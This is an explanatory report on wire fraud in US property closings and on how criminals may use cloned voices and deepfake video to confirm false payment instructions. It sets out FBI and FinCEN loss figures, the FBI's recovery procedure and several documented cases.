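# Voice cloning and impersonation fraud in property closings and wire transfers

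## How a property closing moves money and where impersonators step in

Wire fraud in property sales is the theft of money as it moves between the people who buy, sell and finance a property. The thief usually poses as someone the payer expects to hear from and supplies the wrong account details. The risk is highest around the closing, when the sale is completed and money and title change hands. In the United States, the money normally passes through an escrow or title company ("title company" for short), a neutral firm that holds the parties' funds and pays them out at closing. In some states a lawyer does this instead. Americans lost $275 million to real-estate fraud in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by the National Association of Realtors, the trade body of American estate agents.

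For years the impostors worked mainly by email, and the usual advice was to call and ask. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. This puts that advice in doubt, because people used to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and a criminal can now copy it.

### The payments in an ordinary sale

This invented example follows the typical order of events in the sale of a $400,000 house. The seller accepts an offer, and both sides sign a contract. Within days the buyer pays an $8,000 deposit, called "earnest money", to the title company, which holds it and searches the public records for other claims on the property. Meanwhile, a lender approves the buyer for a $320,000 loan.

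Shortly before closing, the title company calculates how much the buyer still owes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *I'm about to close on a real estate purchase transaction* explains that this sum accounts for the deposit and includes closing costs. In this example, the buyer owes $82,000, which is the $80,000 down payment minus the $8,000 deposit, plus $10,000 in closing costs. The buyer wires this money, often some days before closing, and the lender separately sends $320,000. With the deposit, the title company now holds $410,000.

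Most of that money leaves again almost at once. The seller still owes $210,000 on an old mortgage, so the title company asks the old lender for a payoff figure. Hunt (2026), writing for a title company, describes this as confirming the amount, recipient, payment method and due date, then checking the answer against the title record. Another $24,000 pays the agents and the seller's other costs, and $10,000 pays the buyer's costs. The seller receives the remaining $166,000. By then the seller has signed the deed and the buyer has signed the new mortgage. According to the title insurer Stewart, the county then records the documents, and the new lender and the buyer receive their title insurance policies, which cover defects in the ownership.

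Each of these wires depends on someone trusting wire instructions that someone else sent. The instructions give the bank, account number and account name to which the money should go.

| Payment | Who sends the wire instructions | Who acts on them | Whom a criminal would pose as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Title company, sometimes through an agent | Buyer | Title company, agent or lawyer |
| Buyer's closing funds | Title company | Buyer | Title company, agent or lawyer |
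| Loan money | Title company | Buyer's lender | Title company |
| Mortgage payoff | Seller's old lender | Title company | Old lender |
| Seller's proceeds | Seller | Title company | Seller |

The title company has a role in every row, so criminals can profit both by impersonating it and by deceiving its staff. *Business Email Compromise in the Real Estate Sector*, from the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, FinCEN, covers 2,013 incidents that banks and other institutions reported for 2020 and 2021. Criminals impersonated a title or closing firm in 37% of them.

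The outgoing payments get less attention, but they are large. *Who is liable in cases of wire fraud*, published by CertifID, which sells wire verification, describes a title agent whose firm fell for false payoff instructions three times in one summer because of miscommunication, despite having verification procedures. The firm recovered much of the money but was still $168,000 short. In a seller-side case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2024), someone used an imitated email account to tell a management company's agent where to send the money from a condominium. In seller impersonation, the criminal poses as the owner, sells the property without the real owner's involvement, and takes the proceeds.

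### Why closings attract fraud

Closing payments are large, and most buyers have never made one before. A company that pays the same supplier every month may notice a changed account number, but a home buyer has no earlier number to compare. The contract also sets a closing date, and a buyer who misses it may lose the house, so an urgent message about money looks normal in the week before closing.

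A closing also involves many people the buyer doesn't know. Buyers often don't meet their title agent until they sit down to sign, according to Diane Tomb, head of the title industry's trade association, in *Wire Fraud in Real Estate*, a guide from AARP, the American organisation for older people. Until then, they may know the agent only through email. Criminals can get some of the information they need from listings and property records. The National Association of Realtors describes criminals who pick out a pending sale, build a profile of everyone involved, then hack an email account and wait for the right moment.

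### Why a wire rarely comes back whole

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, settles each payment as it arrives. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes that settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". A victim's bank can ask the bank that holds the receiving account to send the money back, but that account may already be empty.

Money mules empty the account quickly. These are people who receive stolen funds and pass them on, sometimes without knowing what they are doing. FinCEN found that some had met the fraudster on a dating site and opened an account when a supposed boyfriend or fiancé asked them to. Nearly 88% of the incidents began with a transfer to an account in the United States and under 8% with a transfer abroad, so the first destination often looks unremarkable to the sender. The mules then withdraw the money as cash, wire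 it onwards, or use it to buy cashier's checks, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

Some victims get their money back, even though wire transfers are called irrevocable. The outcome is known for 1,400 of the incidents in the Treasury data. The bank stopped the payment in 251, recovered everything in 447, recovered part in 292, and recovered nothing in 410. So about half of these payers lost nothing. But the data come from institutions that spotted and reported a problem, so they probably overstate how often victims in general avoid a loss.

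Speed matters most in recovering stolen money. FinCEN has had more success freezing funds when it learns of the fraud within 72 hours, but a buyer who wires the money several days early has no reason to worry until the closing. AARP describes a New Jersey couple who in 2017 wired $91,500 to an account number that had apparently come from their lawyer. Two days later, when they handed over the proof of payment, the seller's representative said, "That's not our account." They tried to reverse the wire, but it was too late. They had borrowed against their old home to make the payment, and the husband was still working full-time six years later.

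### Diversion by email alone

The New Jersey couple had encountered business email compromise (BEC), in which a fraudster uses a hacked or imitated email account to redirect a payment. According to the FBI's public warning *Business Email Compromise*, this fraud targets everyone in a property sale: buyers, sellers, lawyers, agents and title companies. The false message often asks the recipient to send money to a different account, or to wire it instead of paying by check.

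A prosecution in Alabama shows the usual sequence. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Alabama's *Nigerian National Sentenced To Ten Years For $20 Million Cyber Fraud Scheme* describes a group that sent phishing emails to title companies, agents and property lawyers across the country. Employees who clicked on the link or attachment were asked for their email login, which was sent to the group. Its members then logged in to the employee's account and searched the mail for a buyer with a payment due. When they found one, they emailed the buyer from that account with instructions to wire the money to an account that criminals controlled.

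The address was genuine, so a buyer who inspected it carefully would have found nothing wrong. If a buyer replied to ask whether the instructions were right, the criminals could read the message and answer it. Of the scheme's more than 400 victims, 231 failed to reverse the wire in time and lost the whole payment, an average of about $85,000 each.

In 2015, Tom Cronkright, co-owner of the Michigan title company Sun Title, lost money to a less familiar kind of fraud, in which nobody hacked the firm. *The Story of CertifID* (Cronkright, 2021) recounts that the owner of a petrol station in Grand Rapids sent Sun Title a purchase agreement and asked it to handle the sale. The buyer mailed or delivered a cashier's check, which a bank normally guarantees, for $185,000. Under the agreement, $180,000 of this would go to the seller before closing as a non-refundable deposit. Cronkright calls that "not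 completely uncommon", though in hindsight he thinks it should have been a warning.

The firm deposited the check in its escrow account and waited a few business days. An email then arrived with the seller's wire instructions. Staff asked the bank whether there was any problem with the check, and when the bank said no, they sent the wire. The check then bounced, four days after entering the banking system. The supposed buyer had sent the email and stolen $180,000 of the firm's escrow money.

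The fraud relied on two impersonations. According to Farrell, in *How CertifID is Solving One of the Title Industry's Biggest Problems*, an interview with Cronkright from about three years later, the buyer was a stolen identity, and the same person was running the scheme on companies in six states. The seller was real, but the wire instructions in his name were fake. The fraud also relied on timing, because a bank can reject a check days after the deposit, while wired money is gone the same day. Cronkright mentions the query to the bank but no call to the seller. Speaking to the real owner on a number the firm already had would very likely have exposed the false account.

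Cronkright and his partner sued the people who had received the money. They recovered $140,000 after two years, but he told AARP that the legal fees were higher than that. Adams (2021), in *Here’s How The Founders of CertifID Helped Dismantle a Cyber Syndicate*, attributes the theft to Black Axe, a Nigerian crime syndicate, and says Cronkright testified at the trial of one of its members, Desmond Amadi. This account comes from the verification company that Cronkright later founded, but the method matches the court record. *Texas Man Sentenced For Role In Complex Nigerian Money Laundering Ring*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida, says Amadi's associates cheated title companies with fake cashier's checks in sham property deals.

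In *United States v. Ellis* (2020), an appeal by two other members of the ring, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld a finding of $15.1 million in intended losses. The ring ran several kinds of scam, all without synthetic speech, and the figure counts only losses after October 2013 that the government could connect in some way to the defendants. About $9.3 million of that moved by wire. The other $5.9 million was the value of counterfeit checks that victims received but never cashed.

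### What a copied voice adds

Confirming details by phone has protected at least some closings. In 2024 Raegan Bartlo, a buyer who had worked in banking and cybersecurity, wired $255,000 on false instructions that carried the right branding and details of her purchase. She recovered about half. A second fraudulent email, in the same tone, arrived days before the postponed closing, but it failed. By then, the National Association of Realtors reports, her agent and title company had stopped using email and were confirming everything directly by phone.

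Impersonators can use voice cloning to attack that kind of confirmation. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how cloning works. A neural network called a speaker encoder first reduces a recording to a speaker representation, a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice but not what the person was saying. A second network, already trained on a great deal of other speech, uses those numbers to predict how a typed sentence would sound in that voice. A final component, the vocoder, turns the prediction into audio. Because the second network has already learned how people talk in general, the recording only has to provide the characteristics of one speaker. Some systems need just a few seconds of it, far less than an estate agent's promotional videos contain.

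A criminal can prepare cloned speech in advance and leave it as a voicemail, but a recording can't answer questions. Live cloning removes that limit. One method is voice conversion, in which software takes the words and pitch of the impostor's speech, swaps in the target's speaker representation, and produces the same sentence in the target's voice while the impostor talks. Another is to generate each reply from text quickly enough to keep a conversation going. Sun and colleagues note that conversion carries over a voice's timbre and average intonation but does not reliably reproduce an accent, a weakness that matters on a long call.

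Impersonators rely on more than a cloned voice. Someone who has spent a month reading a hacked mailbox knows the closing date, the sum due and the loan officer's name, and can answer most of the questions a buyer would think to ask. False caller ID makes the call appear to come from the right number. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Mortgage Closing Scams* warns that fraudsters can closely imitate an agent's phone number and email address. Because the false number is the one shown to the person receiving the call, the usual advice is to call back on a number obtained independently of the message.

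Impostors can also fake their appearance on video calls. Face-swapping software tracks the impostor's head movements and expressions through a camera, replaces their face with another person's in each frame, and sends the result to the call as if it were the camera feed. Combined with a cloned voice, this produces a live deepfake, which is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

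How much voice cloning adds to the fraud depends on whether the listener knows the person being impersonated. Cronkright told Farrell around 2018 that a phone call was no longer enough to confirm identity "unless you know the person on the other end". Criminals were already calling title companies and posing as the bank's fraud desk. Any confident voice would do, because the staff didn't know what the fraud desk sounded like. A buyer who has never spoken to the escrow officer is in much the same position.

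Cloning a voice is worth the effort when the target already knows how the person sounds, as with the agent who has phoned every other day since the first viewing, the family lawyer, or the head of the firm. Sun and colleagues cite an early case, from 2019, in which a British energy company transferred $243,000 after an impersonator cloned the voice of its parent firm's chief executive.

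## What the FBI's 2025 complaints show about losses and recovery

The British energy company's loss shows that a cloned voice can trick someone into sending money, but not how often this happens. The closest thing to a national count of payment fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists just over a million complaints received in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion.

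BEC accounted for 24,768 of those complaints and $3.047 billion of the losses. The "real estate" category had 12,368 complaints and $275.1 million in losses. The FBI also labels complaints related to artificial intelligence (AI), whatever the type of crime. In 2025 there were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893.3 million. None of these figures is a count of closing fraud, and the real estate category mostly covers other kinds of complaints.

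### Losses since 2022

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Real-estate complaints | Real-estate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.742 billion | 11,727 | $396.9 million |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | 9,521 | $145.2 million |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | 9,359 | $173.6 million |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | 12,368 | $275.1 million |

The 2022 row comes from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. BEC losses grew by 11% in three years, while losses from all complaints doubled from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion, so BEC's share of the total fell from about 27% to 15%. It is hard to see a wave of successful payment fraud caused by voice cloning in these figures, but criminals could have switched from older methods to cloning without stealing more overall.

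The real-estate figures vary much more from year to year. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2023) reported losses of $213.2 million in 2020 and $350.3 million in 2021. Losses peaked in 2022, then fell by 63% the next year, although the number of complaints fell by only 19%. A few very large cases, or a change in how analysts sorted the complaints, could produce such a drop. Losses in 2025 were 58% higher than in 2024 but still well below the peak.

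### What the FBI means by "real estate"

The FBI defines real-estate fraud as the loss of money from a real-estate investment, or fraud "involving rental or timeshare property", such as when a tenant pays a deposit to someone who doesn't own the flat. If a buyer's closing funds go to a criminal's account, the crime is business email compromise (BEC), which the FBI defines as a scam to obtain unauthorised transfers by compromising email "and other forms of communication such as phone numbers and virtual meeting applications". So a diverted wire is still BEC if the criminal used a cloned voice on the phone or a false face on a video call. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a closing wire in the BEC total can't also be in the real-estate total.

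The size of the losses fits this reading. The average real-estate complaint in 2025 involved about $22,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC. Complainants in their twenties filed 1,986 real-estate complaints and lost about $3,700 each, which looks more like a rental deposit than a down payment.

Older figures are stronger evidence of this. In a 2023 public warning, the FBI separately counted BEC "with a real estate nexus", meaning BEC connected to property. It had 2,284 victims in 2022, who lost $446.1 million. Losses across the entire real-estate category were lower that year, at $396.9 million, despite five times as many complaints. Much of this fraud must therefore be counted outside the category.

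In the same warning, the FBI counted 194 victims and $8.8 million in losses in 2015. The number of victims peaked at 2,593 in 2018, but losses kept growing because the average theft grew from about $94,000 that year to $195,000 in 2022. The FBI thinks rising property prices may explain some of the increase. These figures may include a few payments other than closing wires, such as a diverted commission.

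The series stops there. Neither the FBI's September 2024 update to its BEC warning nor its 2025 annual report gives a property breakdown. Property-related cases made up 16% of BEC losses in 2022. If that share still held in 2025, those cases would have cost about $500 million. This guess relies on a three-year-old ratio, but it is better than $275 million.

The smaller number, $275 million, is nonetheless the one usually cited. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, from the law firm Adams and Reese, describes the category as "primarily involving wire fraud in connection with real estate closings", which doesn't match the FBI's definition. The National Association of Realtors' *1 in 5 Targeted* uses the $275 million to introduce the story of Raegan Bartlo, whose stolen down payment would count as business email compromise (BEC). Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, correctly treats real-estate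 wire fraud as a kind of BEC.

The category for seller impersonation is less clear. Someone who buys land from a false owner has lost money on property, but has also dealt with a stolen identity and perhaps an imitated email account. The complaint might fall into any of three categories, depending on what the victim writes and how an FBI analyst reads it.

### The 1% with an AI label

In 2025, 135 business email compromise (BEC) complaints with the AI label reported losses of $30.3 million, and 115 real-estate complaints with the label reported losses of $2.7 million. These complaints accounted for about 1% of the money lost in each category. They made up 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 0.9% of all real-estate complaints.

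The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, and nobody has to examine a recording. A buyer who hears a good clone of her agent's voice may still believe she spoke to the agent and report a hacked email account. Another victim may mistake a convincing human caller for a machine. Some complaints may mention AI for other reasons, such as a scam that offered shares in an AI company.

The 1% figure could be higher or lower than the true rate of AI use, because some victims don't notice or mention AI and others blame it wrongly. If criminals used AI in 10% of cases and one in ten of those victims noticed and mentioned it, the label would appear on 1% of complaints. It would also appear on 1% if criminals used AI in only 0.5% of cases, all of those victims mentioned it, and an equal number of other victims blamed AI wrongly.

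Even an accurate AI label would not give a rate for voice cloning, because it covers every kind of AI. The FBI's first example of AI in BEC is a chatbot that writes official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and its second is voice cloning. The closest figure to a count of cloned voices is the more than $5 million that victims reported losing in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

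Losses in investment complaints with the AI label came to $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the numbers would look the same if most investment scammers hadn't used AI.

There are other reasons to be careful with the AI label. The average AI-labelled BEC complaint involved $224,000, nearly twice the figure for BEC as a whole, but with only 135 complaints, a handful of large thefts could account for the difference. The listed crime types cover only 13,496 AI-labelled complaints, leaving almost 8,900 without a listed type. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

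### Missing complaints and industry reports

All these totals depend on victims filing complaints, and an unknown number never do, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). For BEC, a broader FBI count provides a partial check. It combines complaints with reports from police and banks, and includes 305,033 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. Victims' complaints to IC3 account for 164,982 of these, or 54%. Some of the others happened abroad, where victims had little reason to contact an American agency, so the gap overstates how many Americans didn't file a complaint.

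Bank reports are incomplete too. FinCEN studied 2,013 property-related incidents for 2020 and 2021, while the FBI counted 3,945 victims in the same two years. Even if every bank report matched an FBI complaint, banks would have missed nearly half of the cases that victims reported to the FBI. Nobody knows how many cases were reported to neither agency.

Companies that sell protection against wire fraud also publish reports, which tend to sound more alarming. CertifID's 2026 *State of Wire Fraud* report, as the National Association of Realtors quotes it, puts cybercrime in real estate at "epidemic" levels. The word doesn't measure how many thefts succeed, and CertifID has an interest in firms feeling threatened.

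FundingShield, which sells fraud checks to mortgage lenders, found that 46.8% of the mortgages it examined in the first quarter of 2025 had at least one problem that could contribute to wire or title fraud, according to National Mortgage News' *Cyberfraud losses and transaction risk continue to climb*. The affected loans had an average of 2.5 problems each. These problems are weaknesses in the paperwork and controls around a loan, not actual thefts, and criminals presumably never exploit most of them.

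### How the FBI tries to stop a wire

A victim who discovers the fraud quickly can ask for help through the FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain, a procedure for freezing stolen money before the thief moves it out of reach. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* describe the main steps:

1. The victim contacts the bank that sent the wire and asks for a recall, which is a request for the receiving bank to return the money. The victim also asks for a "hold harmless" letter, or letter of indemnity. This protects the receiving bank from loss if it returns money that later turns out to belong to its own customer.
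2. The victim files a complaint with IC3, including the names and account numbers on both sides, the banks, the date and the amount.
3. IC3's system forwards the complaint to the Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in February 2018. The team checks that the details are complete and that the case meets its criteria.
4. If the money went to an American account, the team sends the details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. It can also pursue a "second hop", when the money has already moved to another account, if someone supplies the details.
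5. The receiving bank replies, and the team informs the relevant FBI field office.

When a wire goes to another country, the Recovery Asset Team passes the case to FinCEN, the FBI office covering that country and a field office at home. FinCEN then contacts its counterpart abroad and encourages it to stop the payment and return the money (FinCEN, 2026). The foreign agency acts under its own country's laws, so American officials can request a freeze but can't order one.

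The American Land Title Association's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019) listed four conditions a wire had to meet to qualify for the international process: it had to be for at least $50,000, go abroad, be less than 72 hours old and already be the subject of a recall notice through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments. The FBI still refers to thresholds on its public page but gives no numbers, and it tells victims to file a complaint however much they have lost.

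### What a 58% success rate means

In 2025 the FBI's Recovery Asset Team took up 3,900 cases involving $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679.0 million of that, which the FBI calls a 58% success rate. The FBI reports a 61% rate for wires within the United States, where banks froze $507.0 million of $833.0 million. By subtraction, about $331 million went abroad, and banks froze $172.0 million of it, or 52%.

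The overall rate was 66% in 2024. Banks froze more money in 2025, but the amount at stake grew faster. A change in the types of cases may partly explain this. Most kill-chain cases used to be BEC, which often involves one large wire to one account. In 2025 the FBI saw more account takeovers, in which a criminal gains control of a victim's bank account and can send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once.

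The 58% is a share of dollars, so a few large successes can raise it, and it covers only the cases that the team took up. For both reasons, it is not a home buyer's chance of getting the money back. Even if all 3,900 cases had been BEC, they would amount to 16% of the year's BEC complaints. Money that has been frozen must also still be returned to the victim. Since 2015, FinCEN's programme for foreign wires has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover just over $1 billion. Between January 20, 2025 and mid-April 2026, it stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million, though some of the difference may still be on its way back.

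The FBI can sometimes reach a receiving bank when victims and their lawyers can't. In August 2025 a group of home buyers received an email that imitated their lawyers and wired more than $449,000 to a criminal's account. The buyers reported the fraud to their own bank, and their lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank but couldn't. After the buyers complained to IC3, the Recovery Asset Team contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

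Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025, an older buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million on instructions that appeared to come from the title company. The Recovery Asset Team had the account frozen, and the bank found wires from other victims in it. The account holder was also a victim and had been told by a scammer to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

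### How delay reduces the chance of recovery

FinCEN's 72-hour window for victims to report a wire is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't show the odds of recovery after one or two days. Adams (2021), in *Wire transfer fraud recovery*, is much more pessimistic, estimating that success falls to "low single digits" after the first day. Adams wrote for CertifID, which also sells recovery services.

The FBI has recovered money from at least one closing more than a day after the transfer. In March 2024, buyers wired $956,342 after an email that seemed to come from their estate agents. They realised two days later, and the FBI got $955,060 of it stopped and returned. This is a single case that the FBI chose as a success story, so it doesn't show what usually happens after a delay. Adams also advises that the FBI usually gives priority to cases above $1 million. However, the kill chain is used for much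 smaller losses. The average case in 2025 involved about $298,000, and for victims aged 60 and over it was about $102,000.

Recovery depends on whether the thief has already moved the money, which can happen well within 72 hours. In another 2024 case, a victim of BEC sent $6.66 million to an American bank, which froze $5.1 million. The rest had gone to accounts in Spain and China as soon as it arrived. The New Jersey couple robbed in 2017 also noticed after two days, and were too late. The Recovery Asset Team did not exist until the following year, and it could have helped them only if the money had still been there.

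## A Michigan purchase in 2026: the call that confirmed a false wire instruction

The FBI's AI label depends on what victims write in their complaints, so it can't establish what happened on a particular call, though a close look at a single case sometimes can. In September 2026 CNN reported on Brian and Wendy VanDoeselaar, a Michigan couple who wired $66,026.92 to a criminal a few days before they were to buy a home. The false wire instructions came by email. A caller who sounded like their loan officer, the lender's employee in charge of their mortgage, then confirmed them.

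*聲音一模一樣！AI偽造貸款專員逼匯款 夫妻買房頭期款200萬瞬間消失* (中時新聞網, 2026) retold the story for readers in Taiwan, and *Ses Klonlama Dolandırıcılığı* (Kalaycı, 2026) retold it for readers in Turkey. The details below come from these retellings, which agree on the order of events but differ on some points.

### From the email to the cancelled closing

The VanDoeselaars had lived in the same four-bedroom house for 35 years. Brian was 64, and the couple wanted a home with no garden to look after and no snow to clear. After searching for nearly ten years, they settled on a $460,000 apartment in Hudsonville, near Grand Rapids.

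On May 19, 2026, a few days before the scheduled closing, they received an email that seemed to come from their loan officer. It gave them 24 hours to wire $66,026.92 for the down payment and closing costs if they wanted to close on time. The sender's address contained "UnitedsMortgages" instead of "UnitedMortgage". The phone number in the email differed from the loan officer's only in its last two digits.

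Brian then received a phone call. The caller, who Brian thought was the loan officer, confirmed the wire instructions. The couple sent the money.

The buyers suspected nothing until the day before the closing, when the real loan officer sent them a request for payment. Wendy became alarmed and realized that a wire shouldn't take so long to arrive. The closing fell through hours before they were due to sign.

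The couple raised the money a second time from mutual funds and completed the purchase in early June. They filed a complaint with IC3, and the investigation was still open in September. Neither retelling mentions that any of the lost money was recovered. Brian had been close to retiring, and the two were discussing whether they would have to work longer to make up the loss.

### What left a record and what didn't

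An investigator can check most of this story against records. The email still contains the false address and phone number, the bank has a record of the wire, and the real loan officer's request shows when the couple learned the truth. But unless someone recorded the call, the only evidence of how the caller sounded is Brian's memory.

The retellings differ slightly on how closely the voice matched the loan officer's. 中時新聞網 reports that it sounded exactly the same, while Kalaycı reports that Brian described it as very similar. Translation may explain the difference, but "very similar" leaves much more room for a human impostor.

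A third account describes the phone number differently. CertifID's *To Catch a Fraudster* (2026) advertises a webinar from August 12 with a home buyer who had lost more than $60,000 to someone posing as a lender. The page doesn't name the buyer, but the case appears to be the same one. It says the phone number "matched", rather than being two digits off. Both versions could be true. The email may have contained the near-copy, while the caller made the loan officer's real number appear on Brian's screen. Brian believes the caller used a false number. But if the call came from the near-copy, the caller didn't need to fake the number, and Brian could have seen the wrong digits on his screen.

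Tyler Adams, a co-founder of CertifID, also told CNN that the thieves probably had inside information, because the email gave an exact sum and came at the right time. This is a good inference, and investigators could test it by comparing the false request with the real one. If the two sums matched to the cent, the thieves had almost certainly seen the closing paperwork or read the email of the lender, the agent, the title company or the couple.

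Adams also suggested that the thieves cloned the loan officer's voice from clips on social media. This suggestion is weaker because it explains how someone could have made a clone but assumes that there was one.

CertifID's commercial interest is a reason for some caution about these conclusions. Reporters also return to the same expert. In The Nightly's *AI making life easier for business email compromise scammers, cybersecurity experts warn*, Adams again explains a closing theft to CNN, this time from a buyer called Tirthani. So the VanDoeselaar case looks better supported than it is. A CNN report, at least two retellings and what seems to be a webinar cover it, but their accounts of the voice all appear to rely on a single man's recollection of one call.

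### How to tell whether a caller used a clone

Brian plausibly heard a cloned voice. According to CertifID, he had worked with the loan officer for weeks, so the loan officer was no stranger to him. A thief without technical help would have needed some luck and a voice of roughly the right age, sex and accent.

But Brian was also expecting to hear from his loan officer that week about a payment he knew he had to make. A phone line can remove some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another. And by the time he described the call to a reporter, he knew it had been a fraud and had probably heard of voice cloning. For these reasons, even a good witness could remember an ordinary impostor's call the same way.

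Other evidence could settle the matter, though some of it would answer only part of the question.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of the call | Signs of synthetic speech, and how close the voice was to the loan officer's | Possibly everything, if the audio is poor or the detection software unreliable |
| Phone company records | Where the call came from, how long it lasted and whether the displayed number was false | How the caller produced the voice |
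| Records of the account that received the wire | Who opened the account and where the money went next | Anything about the call, especially if the holder was a money mule |
| A seized computer, or an account at a voice-cloning company | Recordings of the loan officer, generated speech and the dates of both | Very little, if the words and dates fit the call |
| Testimony from a member of the group | How the group planned and made the call | Whether the witness is exaggerating or knows only part of the scheme |

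The retellings don't mention how long he spoke to the caller or what he asked. The length of the call would be particularly useful to know, because a real conversation would have required live cloning or a human impostor.

The least useful evidence that AI was used is how convincing the fraud was, though news coverage cites it most often. Raegan Bartlo, the buyer, had a background in cybersecurity and knew what to look for in a scammer's email. A news story about her in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, describes the false email as conversational and professional, with no grammatical mistakes. Cybersecurity experts consider those qualities typical of AI-generated text, but competent people also write this way, and a thief inside a hacked mailbox can copy the wording of real messages.

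Statistics about phone fraud similarly don't show how many criminals have started using voice cloning. *AI voice cloning is here, and it's coming for closings* (Pipitone, 2026) begins with two figures on vishing, or phishing by phone. The security company CrowdStrike found that vishing attacks rose 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. According to Cisco's security researchers, vishing made up more than 60% of the phishing incidents they helped clients deal with in early 2025. Both figures include calls from criminals using their own voices. They do show that criminals are phoning people more, which would make cloning more useful to them.

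A sensible rule is to call cloning "suspected" when the evidence is a listener's impression, and "established" only when there is a recording that stands up to analysis, the generated audio itself, or credible testimony from someone involved. By that rule, cloning is suspected in the VanDoeselaar case. The suspicion is plausible, more so than in most cases, because the victim knew the voice.

### What the call added to the email

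The thieves may not have needed to phone. Ostrowski, in *Mortgage wire fraud*, describes an almost identical theft in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Tim Myers was waiting for wire instructions when he got an email, apparently from his loan officer, asking for his down payment within the next few hours. He and his wife went to a bank branch and wired $34,000. Ostrowski mentions no phone call between the email and the wire. Everything seemed fine until the next day, when the title company got in touch about the payment.

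Another couple, Matthew and Stefanie Brock of Haines City, Florida, were due to close on a house in January 2025. Police found that criminals had posed as the couple's title company by changing one letter of its email address, according to News 6's *Haines City couple falls victim to wire fraud during home purchase* (2025). The Brocks lost $38,000, as FOX 35's *Couple hoping to save others from the fate they suffered* reports.

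The email to the VanDoeselaars had everything that worked in these cases: a trusted sender, a nearly correct address, a payment the buyers were expecting and very little time. The couple told CNN that they had so many documents and deadlines that the message looked like one more step. Perhaps they would have paid even without the phone call.

The call made a difference only if Brian would otherwise have checked the instructions himself. If he had phoned the loan officer at the number he had been calling for weeks, he would have learned that the email was false. The number in the email would probably have connected him to the thieves, and a familiar voice would have helped them there too. Because the thieves phoned first, he never had to choose which number to call. He got the confirmation a careful buyer is supposed to get, but from a caller who had picked the moment and knew why he might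 be worried.

That part of the fraud did not require AI. An incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling, and that would be true even if the voice had sounded nothing like the loan officer's.

Still, the voice probably made a difference to what Brian did next. Plenty of buyers would have believed a stranger who claimed to be the loan officer's assistant, but any who had doubts could have asked the loan officer. That check isn't available when the caller seems to be the loan officer. Adams told CNN that it is hard to distrust a voice when it belongs to someone in your phone's contacts.

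A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion agrees that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. She was talking to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, about a much more frightening call, in which panic also helps the scammer. The VanDoeselaars were busy and in a hurry, but their call was reassuring, and a reassuring call gives the listener less reason to stop and think.

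The call may also have delayed the couple's discovery of the fraud, giving the thieves more time to move the money. A buyer who thinks he has discussed the payment with his lender has no reason to ask whether it arrived. The 24-hour deadline suggests that the money left by about May 20, and the couple discovered the fraud only when the real request came, the day before the closing.

### The California couple and the $720,000

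A more dramatic story circulates in warnings about deepfakes in property sales. In it, a California couple lose $720,000 after a Zoom call with a fake version of their lawyer. The story's origin is untraced. It may be true, but without a named victim, a police report or a court filing, it isn't evidence that such a call took place.

Escrow and title companies handle most closings in California, and many home buyers there never hire a lawyer, so a lawyer giving payment instructions by video would be less routine than in a state where lawyers run the closing. Some California buyers do use a lawyer, so this is a reason to ask for more information, not to dismiss the story. The lawyer's name would help most. A lawyer whose face and voice had been used to rob a client would have good reason to report it, and could say whether the meeting was real.

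Readers could easily confuse the $720,000 story with a better sourced one from the same state. Yu (2026), in *Couple shares warning after nearly losing down payment in mortgage fraud*, interviewed a Southern California couple who gave only their first names, Lynette and Scott. They had been emailing their mortgage broker about a down payment when they received a message that looked like the broker's, except for a misspelled word in the sender's address. They nearly lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The impostor used email and posed as a broker rather than a lawyer, so this case does not support the $720,000 story.

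The VanDoeselaar case is much stronger than the Zoom story because it has named victims, a date, an exact sum and a complaint that the FBI can investigate. The handful of cases compared here is not a survey, so other closings from 2025 or 2026 may offer firmer evidence of a cloned voice. The Brocks' theft is documented in a police report, and the public has seen less evidence of the VanDoeselaars' call. But the police described one altered letter in an email address in the Brocks' case, not a cloned voice.

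## A Florida land sale in 2024: a fake seller on a video call

In Hallandale Beach, Florida, someone posed as the seller of a vacant lot, and the title company insisted on seeing the person. Several people watched the resulting video call, and local television described the footage. In the VanDoeselaars' case, the thieves chose when to phone, and only Brian can say how the caller sounded.

### How the sale fell apart

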